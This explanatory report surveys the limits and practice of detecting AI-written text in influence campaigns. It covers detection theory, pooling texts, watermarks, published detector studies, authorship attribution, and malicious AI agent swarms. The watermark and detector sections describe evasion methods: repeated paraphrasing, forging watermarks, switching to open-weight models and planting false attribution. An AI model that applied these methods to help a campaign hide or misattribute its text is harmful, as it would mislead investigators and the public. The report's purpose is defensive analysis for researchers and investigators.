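A leaderboard can also be useful without identifying the fake votes. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes that a platform publish how many fake votes each claim could withstand. Suppose one model beats another in 11,000 of 20,000 comparisons, a lead of 2,000 votes. An attacker would have had to add about 2,000 fake votes to create that lead between two equal models. The published number would be somewhat lower, to allow for chance. If the attacker could change existing votes, about half as many would be enough.

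The guarantee holds even if the attacker watches the published number and casts all the fake votes in one burst. Using 1.8 million real votes, Khosravi and Huo found that rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when they made claims about every pair at once, the method couldn't certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming all the votes were genuine.

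## What does mathematics say about the limits of recognising AI-written text?

An operator can use a language model to reword posts, translate articles or write cover stories. A detector that recognised machine-written text would help investigators find this material, although it couldn't show who had published it. Two papers describe mathematically how good such a detector can be. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on what anyone can learn from a single text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows how that limit loosens when many texts come from one source.

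### Total variation distance

Suppose someone tosses one of two coins. The fair coin lands heads 50% of the time and the bent one 60%. An observer sees one toss and must guess which coin it was. The best strategy is to guess "bent" after heads and "fair" after tails. This is right 60% of the time when the coin is bent and 50% when it is fair, or 55% on average if both coins are equally likely.

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources measures how much better than chance the best guess can be. To calculate it, add up the differences between the two probabilities of every possible outcome and halve the total:

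TV = ½ Σ<sub>*x*</sub> |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

For the coins, the probabilities of heads and tails each differ by 0.1, so TV is 0.1. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which gives the 55% above. A TV of 0 means the sources are identical, and a TV of 1 means no outcome could come from both.

The same formula applies to writing if *x* runs over every possible text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) compares human and machine writing to two lotteries that give each text some chance of being drawn. Any text that both lotteries could produce, such as a stock phrase of thanks, leaves some doubt about its source. A better detector can approach the best possible accuracy, but it can't recover information that the text doesn't contain.

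### The best possible detector for one text

Sadasivan and colleagues turned this idea into a limit on AUC. Whatever threshold a detector uses, the share of machine-written texts that it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Plotting the highest permitted catch rate against the false positive rate and measuring the area under the line gives

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Best accuracy if half the texts are machine-written | Most it can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
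|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% | 11% |

The last column matters most on the web, where false alarms quickly outnumber correct detections. A detector can catch 95% of machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate only if TV is at least 0.94.

Even the ideal detector may not reach the limit on AUC. The two coins, for example, have a TV of 0.1, but the best AUC from a single toss is 0.55, below the table's 0.595. Chakraborty and colleagues treat the limit as reachable for any two sources. This is too optimistic, as the coins show, but the error makes little difference to their main argument.

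### Do better models write more like people?

The limit implies that detection gets harder over time only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-written text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it does.

The assumption has a respectable basis. During pretraining, a model learns to predict human text, and better prediction means that its probabilities are closer to the real ones. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, had already connected this to detection. At a fixed false positive rate, the chance of missing machine-written text falls roughly as

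e<sup>−*nD*</sup>

where *n* is the number of tokens and *D* measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect model would. If a better model halves *D*, a detector needs about twice as many tokens to do equally well.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the assumption in two experiments. They first trained small networks on invented sequences of three tokens, simple enough that they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the source. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the kind of web text it had learned from. There are too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared the order in which the groups appeared. The larger models again came closer to the text they were compared with.

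The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks because the measured distances are only minimum values. Sorting words into groups can hide differences between two sources but can't create any, so the minimum could fall as models grew even if the full distance stayed the same.

A more basic problem is that GPT-2 was trained only to predict text. Developers of commercial chatbots also tune them to give helpful answers, and this tuning doesn't reward them for matching the whole range of human writing, with its typos, digressions and poor explanations. A chatbot that included these as often as people do would be a worse product. Chakraborty and colleagues make the related point that a model which helps people write better may differ from them because its writing is better.

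Recent evidence supports this objection. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that two commercial detectors often mistook text from models without this tuning for human writing, but not text from the tuned versions. By contrast, Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, argues that perfect detection is mathematically impossible because training drives models toward human writing. That argument depends on the original goal of pretraining, but most people use models that developers have also trained for other goals.

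A propagandist doesn't have to use a chatbot's default style, though. The limit holds for any two sources of text, including a newspaper and a model tuned to imitate it. Better models may therefore help propagandists reduce the distance from human writing, even if the models' default output doesn't get any closer to it.

It is possible to check part of the assumption without calculating TV. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that a detector's accuracy on an even mix of human and machine text sets a minimum for the distance:

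TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

A detector that is right 90% of the time therefore shows that the total variation distance (TV) is at least 0.8 for that kind of text. If detectors remain this accurate on text from newer models, TV is still large. But low accuracy doesn't show that TV is small, because a better detector might succeed on the same texts.

### Many kinds of human writing

These calculations treat all human writing as coming from one source. But a novelist, a news agency and someone writing in a second language produce very different text, and some of them may write more like a model than others.

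Garland calculates what this means for false accusations. Suppose a fraction *π* of writers are each within a distance *δ* of the model's style. A detector that catches a share *β* of machine-written texts must then have an average false positive rate of at least

*π*(*β* − *δ*)

If 10% of writers are within a distance of 0.05 of the model, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written texts must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of human ones. If the false positive rate had to be at most 1% for every individual writer, and the writer closest to the model were at a distance of 0.05, the detector could catch no more than 6% of machine-written texts.

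Garland chose these figures to illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured *π* or *δ* for real writers. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. At least some of these errors probably came from the detectors rather than from a large overlap, and better detectors could avoid them. Another group built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test for graduate school applicants, and reported near-perfect results with no sign of bias against non-native writers.

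Garland's result would hold even if models stopped improving. A detector that caught most machine-written news could still wrongly flag honest outlets that write in a similar style. Small outlets publishing in a second language could be especially at risk of this.

### Why many texts are easier than one

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that investigators often have more than one text. Their example is a Twitter account, which may have thousands of posts. Even if each post provides very little evidence, the evidence adds up.

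Suppose 30% of human articles and 40% of a model's articles have some combination of features, such as sentence length and choice of connecting words. One article is weak evidence, since the distance based on this combination is only 0.1. But among 1,000 articles, about 300 would have the combination if people wrote them and about 400 if the model did. A detector could set the cutoff at 350. Chance rarely moves the count by 50, so each kind of error has a probability of at most e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7%.

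In general, if the distance for a single text is *d*, the distance for *n* independent texts from one source is at least

1 − 2e<sup>−*nd*²/2</sup>

With *d* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000, this gives about 0.987, so the best detector would be right at least 99.3% of the time if both sources were equally likely. With *n* = 100, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The real distance may still be large, as with the fair and bent coins, where it is about 0.69 after 100 tosses.

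The number of texts needed grows with the square of how close the two sources are:

| Distance for one text | Texts that guarantee a pooled distance of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.1 | about 740 |
| 0.05 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01 | about 74,000 |

This is consistent with the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues describe for a single text as *d* shrinks. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how many more texts make up for a smaller *d*. Halving *d* requires four times as many texts, so a better model can hide a small campaign much more easily than a very large one.

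Chakraborty and colleagues also tested pooling on real text. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same kind of source, instead of one, raised its AUC from 73% to 97%. That gain is surprisingly large, because if the scores formed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise the AUC to only about 81%. The researchers built the pairs by recombining passages from one dataset, so some passages may have appeared in both the training and test pairs.

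### When a campaign supplies the samples

A persistent campaign produces the large samples that pooling needs, since even a small website could publish 1,000 articles in a year. But the guarantee applies only if the investigator knows which texts belong together and the texts are close to independent.

Mixing a campaign's articles with other people's quickly weakens the evidence. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves that if a share *α* of the text is human-like, the distance falls from *d* to (1 − *α*)*d*. The same arithmetic applies to a mixed pool of articles. If only a tenth of them belong to the campaign, a distance of 0.1 falls to 0.01, and the required number of articles rises from about 740 to about 74,000. An operator could get the same effect by having people write most of the text, or by copying it.

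Investigators can identify the groups through coordination detection or shared hosting records, but by then they have done much of the investigation. If they already have evidence that one hidden operator controls 50 sites, learning that a model wrote the articles adds little.

Independence is harder to achieve. If an operator asks a model for 50 versions of each of 20 stories, the 1,000 articles won't be independent, because versions of the same story will share much of their content and perhaps their style. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to such cases with a measure of dependence, *ρ*, which is 0 if the texts are independent and 1 if the earlier texts in a batch fully determine what to expect from the next one.

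For these 20 batches of 50, with *d* = 0.1, the extended formula guarantees a distance of at least 0.97 when *ρ* is 0 and at least 0.37 when *ρ* is 0.02, but guarantees nothing when *ρ* is 0.03. The real distance could be much higher, but even slight dependence is enough to undermine the proof. However, articles that resemble one another are easier to find by coordination detection.

Pooling can also magnify a detector's bias. In the example with the cutoff of 350, suppose an honest site has an unusual house style, and 38% of its articles contain the suspicious combination of features. Among 1,000 articles, about 380 would have it, and the detector would wrongly flag the site about 97% of the time. Pooling more articles would make this error even more likely. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every honest site matches the average for human writing.

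Chance errors are less of a problem. If an investigator tested 10,000 honest sites that matched the average, up to 67 could exceed the cutoff by chance. Using about 1,840 articles from each site instead of 1,000 would reduce that to one at most. Pooling therefore works best when the investigator knows what honest text should look like, which is hard to know for ordinary writing.

### Watermarks

A watermark avoids much of this difficulty. The model's provider adds a statistical pattern to the generated text, and someone with the secret key can test for it later. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this as increasing the distance between human and machine text, so that a detector needs fewer samples.

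In one well-known design, which Sadasivan and colleagues describe, the key and the preceding token determine a "green list" of words for the next position. The list changes from one position to the next. The model favours words on the list, while someone writing without the key will use them only as often as chance predicts. To test a text, the detector counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

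where *T* is the number of tokens, *γ* the share expected on the list by chance, and *G* the number found. The top of the formula is the number of extra green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and each green list contains a quarter of the vocabulary. An unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. If the detector finds 80, z is 30/6.12, or 4.9. Fewer than one unmarked text in 400,000 would score that high.

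Now suppose that a person wrote most of the text, so only a tenth of it carries the mark. The 20 marked tokens contribute about 8 green ones and the other 180 contribute 45, for a total of 53. That makes z about 0.5, which nearly a third of unmarked texts would exceed. Getting back to 4.9 would take about 20,000 tokens, or 100 texts of this length.

Pooling those 100 texts is safer than pooling ordinary writing, because the expected share of green tokens is a quarter whatever the author's style. A second-language writer is no more likely than a novelist to choose words from the secret list. The detector must count repeated phrases only once, because the same pair of tokens always gives the same result. Otherwise, a site that reused one slogan could look marked by accident.

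### Removing and forging a watermark

A watermark depends on the exact choice of words, so rewriting the text can remove it. Sadasivan and colleagues used models to repeatedly paraphrase watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens. The detector caught 99.3% of the original passages at a 1% false positive rate. Its detection rate fell below 50% after two rounds of paraphrasing, and to as little as 9.7% when the attacker kept whichever version the detector rated least likely to be watermarked. Human raters thought about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the original content well.

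An operator needs access to the detector to choose the least suspicious version, so providers have good reason to limit who can use it. Limiting access doesn't help against an operator who paraphrases everything several times.

Someone can also forge a watermark. The researchers queried a marked model a million times and estimated the green lists that followed 181 common English words. They then built a tool that used these estimates to help people write text that tested as marked. The detector's AUC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, meaning that it almost always scored the forged human text as more likely to be marked than the model's own. A campaign could forge a watermark to make its articles seem to come from a particular company's model.

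A provider could instead store everything its model writes and search for similar passages. Paraphrasing reduced this method's accuracy too, from 100% to below 60%, and keeping every user's conversations would be a serious privacy problem.

### Who marks text now?

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose between suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a key and a few preceding words determine the choice instead. Anthropic says this doesn't affect the quality of the text. Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

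The method works best when many different word choices would be acceptable. It leaves little detectable signal in short passages, computer code or factual statements with only one right answer, and a complete rewrite removes the signal. If Claude only lightly proofreads someone else's text, the result may contain too few of Claude's words to detect.

A translation, however, carries the watermark throughout, since Claude chooses every word. If an operator used Claude to translate a Telegram post, the translation could test positive even though a person wrote the original. An honest newspaper's translation could also test positive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the similar example of a press release that people drafted and Claude then cleaned up or translated.

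Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists many older models as well as the new ones. For some of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. A campaign that ran one of these models through its own software could easily change those settings.

Anthropic offers detection only as a private preview. Applications are open to regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions, EU civil society groups, and some companies that need to check their own Claude output. The description doesn't mention search companies or rival developers that want to screen web pages. Those companies would also need a detector from every other provider, because Anthropic's key can't identify text from other providers' models.

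### What does EU law require?

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the article requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. The duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

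The European Commission also published a code of practice on how to comply with the marking duty. The duty is mandatory, but another firm, Addleshaw Goddard (2026), describes the code as voluntary. Anthropic says about 190 organisations, including several other major AI providers, have signed it.

According to the law firm Cobalt, people and companies that use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose clearly when text they generate on matters of public interest is artificial. This should make honest publishers easier to identify, but an operator who hides behind an invented institute is unlikely to disclose this voluntarily.

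### Models without a watermark

An operator can avoid all these marks by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. SynthID-Text adds its watermark by controlling how the software picks each word, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can change that software to leave the watermark out. Sadasivan and colleagues warned that watermarking would prevent misuse only if every major model used it, since an operator could otherwise pick one that didn't.

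The operator also doesn't need the best model available. In the planted Telegram campaigns, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B wrote posts that most of the detectors missed. An operator who preferred a stronger, marked model could have it write the articles and then paraphrase them with an open-weight one.

Watermarks will therefore be most common in text from people with no reason to avoid them. Suppose 40% of honest news articles carried a watermark because journalists used mainstream chatbots to translate or edit, while only 5% of a campaign's articles did. Finding a watermark would cut the odds that an article belonged to the campaign by a factor of eight. Finding no watermark would raise those odds by a factor of only about 1.6, because most honest articles wouldn't have one either.

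## Has AI-written text become harder to recognise as models improved?

Text from a newer model is somewhat harder for any given detector to recognise, but detectors have improved by much more, so the best ones of late 2026 recognise AI-written text far more reliably than those of 2024 did. Mathematical limits would rule out reliable detection only if models' default writing were nearly identical to people's, and so far it isn't.

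### Fifteen models as writers and detectors

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 15 general-purpose models as both writers and detectors. Two were from 2023 and early 2024 (including GPT-3.5), five from 2024–25 (including GPT-4o), and eight from 2026 (including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

The researchers took 1,000 human-written texts from a public benchmark, with 1,000 prompts that matched their topics and styles. Each model wrote one text per prompt, usually aiming for 150–300 words. Without any special training for the task, every model then labelled each of the 15,000 machine-written texts and 1,000 human ones "human" or "machine" and gave a reason.

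This table shows the average accuracy for each pairing of generations. Each test gave human-written and machine-written texts equal weight, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Who wrote the machine text | Detectors from 2023–24 | Detectors from 2024–25 | Detectors from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2023–24 | 51.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| Models from 2024–25 | 51.9% | 61.9% | 95.1% |
| Models from 2026 | 52.6% | 57.7% | 91.5% |
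| Average | 52.0% | 60.5% | 93.7% |

Detectors' accuracy on text from the same period rose from 51.5% to 61.9% and then 91.5%. The 2026 detectors were only 3.6 points less accurate on the newest text than on text from the previous generation.

That small drop in accuracy corresponds to a large rise in the 2026 detectors' miss rate, from 6.1% on text from 2024–25 models to 13.4% on text from 2026 models. An operator who switched to a newer model would therefore get about twice as many articles past them. The 2026 detectors still did better than those of 2024–25, which missed about 40% of the text from models of their own generation.

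The earliest detectors labelled almost everything as human and so missed more than 80% of machine-written text. Those from 2024–25 caught more but wrongly flagged 36.5% of human texts, compared with 3.6% for the 2026 detectors.

Even among the 2026 models, average accuracy ranged from about 84% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On text from the 2026 models alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 98.6% of the time. This accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.97, out of a maximum of 1, between that text and the human texts.

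These numbers have three limitations. The human texts have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the texts easier to recognise as human. The earliest generation had only two models, because companies had already withdrawn many of the others. The prompts asked for plain prose on a topic, so the test doesn't show how recognisable a model's text would be if someone asked it to imitate a particular newspaper.

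Yuan and colleagues found that models were not consistently better at recognising their own writing. Four of the 15 models did significantly better on their own text than on text from other models of the same generation, and three did significantly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate on its own text, at 94%, than on any other model's.

### Seventy-two models as detectors

The second study covers more models and harder cases. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model read 860 documents, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. For each document, it judged who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas, meaning the claims, events and organisation.

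A person or a model can supply either, which makes four combinations. The researchers averaged accuracy over the four, so a detector that always answered "human" would score 50% on prose.

| Detector | Prose | Ideas | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026, the best open-weight model) | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 94% | 97% | 91% |

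The scores for ideas are less certain than those for prose. Only 50 documents, all short stories, combined a model's ideas with human prose, yet they count for a quarter of every average.

Detection improved in step with general ability. Across the 61 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation between that score and the share of documents where a model got both answers right was 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Desai and colleagues suggest that exposure also helps, since models now train on web text that includes a lot of machine-written material. They cite an estimate that 31% of the text in a quality-filtered web sample from August 2026 was AI-generated. The correlation can't separate the two explanations, because the more capable models are mostly also the more recent ones.

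The low false positive rates are the most impressive result. Ten models also classified a much larger collection, which included 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human-written. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged the prose of one, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about ten each. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none. Zero errors in a sample of that size is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.03%.

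The researchers had also cleaned this sample by removing old web pages with AI-written summaries attached, machine-translated spam, and everything that wasn't in English. That makes sense for measuring errors on human writing, but a developer screening a web crawl has to deal with all of those pages. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram labelled human, and other models flagged up to 5% of a similar set. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody could check who had written the articles.

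To check whether the models had memorised the benchmarks, the researchers tested them on 200 stories published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The researchers also checked whether the models were using dates as a clue, since a text from 2015 is almost certainly human. They changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. For each of three leading models, this altered at most four of the 190 verdicts on prose, no more than rerunning the same test did.

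One of the study's authors works for Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector and gave the project free credits. The main finding, that general-purpose models now match Pangram, doesn't obviously benefit the company. But the study used Pangram's labels as the standard for its checks on recent news, so any mistake that Pangram and the models shared would go undetected.

The two studies also show that detection accuracy depends heavily on which texts are tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% in the first study, but in the second it classified the prose correctly in only 82% of documents. The first study used only texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, while the second included human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, which are much harder to classify.

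### How trained detectors work

A trained detector such as Pangram is built only to distinguish AI-written text from human-written text. Its developer collects many texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjusts a classifier until it separates the two. Some classifiers use features that people have chosen, such as sentence length or vocabulary. Others start from a small language model, such as RoBERTa, and learn their own features from the labelled texts.

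One widely used feature is perplexity, which measures how badly a reference model predicts a text. If the text has *T* tokens and the reference model gave token *t* a probability of *p<sub>t</sub>*, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p<sub>t</sub>* )

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used a small version of GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of thousands of answers that people and ChatGPT gave to the same questions. The median was 44 for people's answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. A perplexity of 44 means that GPT-2's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice between 44 equally likely tokens. Ranking the answers by perplexity alone distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.91.

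Detectors improve a lot when they combine several features. Chatbots' sentences tend to be uniformly predictable, while people's vary. Chatbots also overuse connecting words and stock phrases such as "in summary". A classifier with more than 60 features, including these, had an AUC of 0.9996 when the test texts came from the same dataset as the training texts. RoBERTa reached 0.9994.

General-purpose models did much worse in the same benchmark. The best, GPT-4o-mini, had an AUC of 0.91, and models with fewer than 2 billion weights were close to guessing. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, likewise calls asking a chatbot whether a text is AI-written "highly unreliable". That was a fair description of models from a year or two earlier, but both of the larger studies show that it no longer holds for the strongest models.

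### New topics and new models

A trained detector that scores almost perfectly on one dataset can do much worse on another. Baidya and colleagues trained detectors on answers by people and ChatGPT, then tested them on a second set of answers by people and another model, Mistral-7B. The AUC of the detector based on RoBERTa fell only slightly, to 0.974, but its accuracy at the usual threshold fell from 97% to 80%, which means it wrongly flagged about 40% of the human answers. A detector based on DeBERTa, another small language model, wrongly flagged about 85% of them.

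This kind of failure barely affects AUC, because the detector still ranked most AI answers above most human ones. Its threshold was wrong for the new data. An investigator could move the threshold after checking some human texts of the new kind, but would need to be certain that people wrote them.

Both datasets take most of their human answers from the same Reddit forum, so an unfamiliar subject can't be the whole explanation. The detectors were probably relying on some quirk in how the first dataset was built.

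*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for such peculiarities by training classifiers on 30 features of writing and measuring how much each feature contributed to the classifications. The classifiers had an F1 score of 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, but the most influential features differed markedly between the two. The human texts in the first benchmark were largely fiction (much of it from Project Gutenberg's library of old books) and texts whose authors had tried to disguise their style. Those in the second came from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. A classifier can therefore do well on the first benchmark by learning to recognise fiction, which does not help it classify translated war news.

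Detectors can be less accurate on text from a new model, just as they can on a new dataset. Hao generated essays with seven OpenAI models, using two prompts from the Graduate Record Examination, and trained a separate detector for each model. Detectors trained on essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini worked fairly well on essays from the other three models, with AUCs above 0.8. They generally performed poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5.

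The newer essays were still easy to tell from human ones, but they differed from the older AI essays that most of the detectors had learned from. A detector trained on o4-mini worked on GPT-5, and vice versa, while a single detector trained on all seven models recognised each of them very well. These results don't show that newer models write more like people. The test was small, with 100 human essays on two topics, but it suggests that developers can often fix a trained detector that struggles with a new model by adding that model's text to its training data.

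### Short, translated and mixed texts

Short texts give detectors less evidence. Hao notes that accuracy drops sharply for short responses, and that asking whether AI wrote a single word is meaningless. The documents in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words. Many Telegram posts and web comments are a small fraction of that length, so the headline accuracies probably don't apply to them.

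Results for languages other than English are also scarce. Desai and colleagues report false positive rates only for English because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of their other texts. The Pravda network relies on machine translation, so its pages are the kind of text that the researchers excluded.

People disagree about whether a text counts as AI-written when a person and a model both contributed to it. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5% of texts that were entirely AI-written, but only 81% of those in which a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. The researchers counted all of the second group as AI prose, including the lightest edits in one dataset, which changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram treats a text as AI-assisted only after more substantial editing, so the researchers didn't score it on these texts. A developer who wants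 to keep honest writers' pages might prefer Pangram's definition.

Light rewriting with a weak model can make AI text easier to recognise. Baidya and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion weights to lightly rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two question sets. They tested five detectors on both sets, and the AUC rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, a small detector's AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.951, although they write that the rise happened "without exception". The AUC probably rose in the other nine because the small model added its own patterns to ChatGPT's. A second, heavier rewrite lowered the AUC below its starting point in eight of the ten.

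Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) report in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* that deliberate evasion can cut a leading detector's detection rate from 77% to 24%, at up to 30 times the cost per text.

Detectors may also treat specific details as a sign of human writing. When several models in Yuan and colleagues' study mistook AI text for human writing, their explanations tended to mention such details or apparent expertise. False stories often contain invented names and places, which might make them look more human to such a detector. This evidence is indirect, since a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.

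### Which model, and which person?

Knowing which AI wrote a text would usually help an investigator more than knowing only that an AI wrote it. Desai and colleagues tested whether the source could be identified, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, without a list to choose from, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. It almost never named the exact model for texts by models released in 2026.

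The three best detectors wrongly attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Both are Chinese open-weight models, and Anthropic has accused their developers of training on Claude's output, which could explain the resemblance. An operator who wanted to avoid watermarks and account bans would probably choose an open-weight model. An investigator who trusted the detector might then ask the wrong company for its records.

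Models can also identify some human authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the text of these reviews nor their authors had ever been public. It named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% when the account had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the previous year. When it reported at least 25% confidence in a name, it was right 87% of the time.

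In principle, this could expose a propagandist who writes anonymously for one site and under a real name elsewhere. It works mainly for people who have published a lot, and it almost never worked on public peer reviews that Pangram labelled AI-generated. It would expose whistleblowers and dissidents just as easily. An operator could also plant a false lead by imitating someone else's writing. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote two imitations of each of 166 Reddit users who were very familiar to it and whose writing it could recognise. In 45% of cases, it then attributed at least one of the two imitations to the real user.

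### AI-written text and manipulation

Even a perfect AI-text detector wouldn't be a manipulation detector. Each of the four combinations that Desai and colleagues distinguish can come from a campaign or from an honest writer:

| Ideas | Prose | A campaign | An honest writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | A propagandist's post that software copies to 80 sites | A reporter's article |
| Human | AI | A contractor's talking points that a chatbot turns into articles | A reporter's notes that a chatbot writes up or translates |
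| AI | AI | Invented news that nobody reads before publication | An automated summary labelled as such |
| AI | Human | A paid writer who follows a chatbot's outline | A blogger who asks a chatbot what to cover |

The Pravda network's copied articles belong mostly in the first row, so a detector would be right to classify them as human-written, although it might flag the machine-translated editions.

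Honest AI-written text is now common enough to swamp any campaign's output. Of 1,559 public peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected in the autumn of 2026, Pangram labelled 770 as AI-generated, though the reviewers weren't trying to manipulate a language model.

The growth of ordinary AI writing has made AI-text detection less useful for finding campaigns, even as its accuracy has improved. Suppose a million web pages include 1,000 from a campaign, all written by a model, and a detector never makes a mistake:

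| Other pages written by a model | Pages flagged | Share of flagged pages from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,990 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 100,900 | 1.0% |
| 31% | 310,690 | 0.3% |

The last row uses the estimated share of AI text in the August 2026 web sample. At that share, a flag makes a page only about three times as likely to belong to the campaign as it was before the flag.

AI-text detection is more useful where a text's value depends on a person having written it. An eyewitness account, a product review or a comment from a local resident misleads readers if no such person exists. So does a news site that lists six reporters when a model wrote all of their articles. Investigators would still have to allow for real reporters who write with a chatbot's help and real witnesses who use one to translate.

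It could also add to the evidence that several sites are connected. If 50 supposedly unrelated sites switched from human writing to the same company's models in the same week, one operator might be behind them. An investigator would have to check whether that company had just released a popular model, because the release might have led many honest publishers to switch that week too.

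## Who can adapt faster and more cheaply, campaigns or defenders?

Campaigns can change tactics within hours and pay almost nothing to generate text, while investigators have often taken months to find them. But an operator can't change the copy of a page that a crawler has already archived, so defenders have more than one chance to detect it.

### The case that defenders fall behind

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that swarms of AI agents will outpace today's detectors. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. In a malicious swarm, each agent keeps a lasting identity and memory. The agents pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adjust to people's responses, and work across several platforms with little human supervision.

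Coordination detectors look for similarities between accounts, which were easy to find when botnets copied text and posted on a schedule. In a swarm of AI-run accounts, each can have its own slang, profile picture and posting rhythm, which removes much of that similarity. The swarm can also test many versions of a message, keep the ones that get a response, and repeat this far faster than human staff could.

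In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human operators to run its Twitter campaign. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use this campaign to illustrate how human staffing imposes limits on cost and pace that AI could remove. However, a staff shortage may not have been what limited the campaign, and an AI swarm that attracted the same 1% of users would have the same problem.

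They also warn that swarms could fill the web with fake chatter that models absorb the next time developers train them. The ability to learn from responses would help less here, because an operator has to wait for a new model, often for months, and then can't easily tell which of thousands of posts influenced it. An operator who targets a chatbot's searches instead can ask it a question the next day and see whether a page changed the answer.

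Schroeder and colleagues call defence "a persistent arms race between detection and evasion" and aim to make attacks more expensive, since they don't think all attacks can be prevented. They want platforms to monitor live traffic for unusual coordination, with public audits, and to offer users an optional filter that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Researchers would test detectors against simulated swarms, and an international "AI Influence Observatory" would pool evidence. They also propose cutting the profits of companies that sell fake engagement and making it easier for people to prove they are human without revealing their names.

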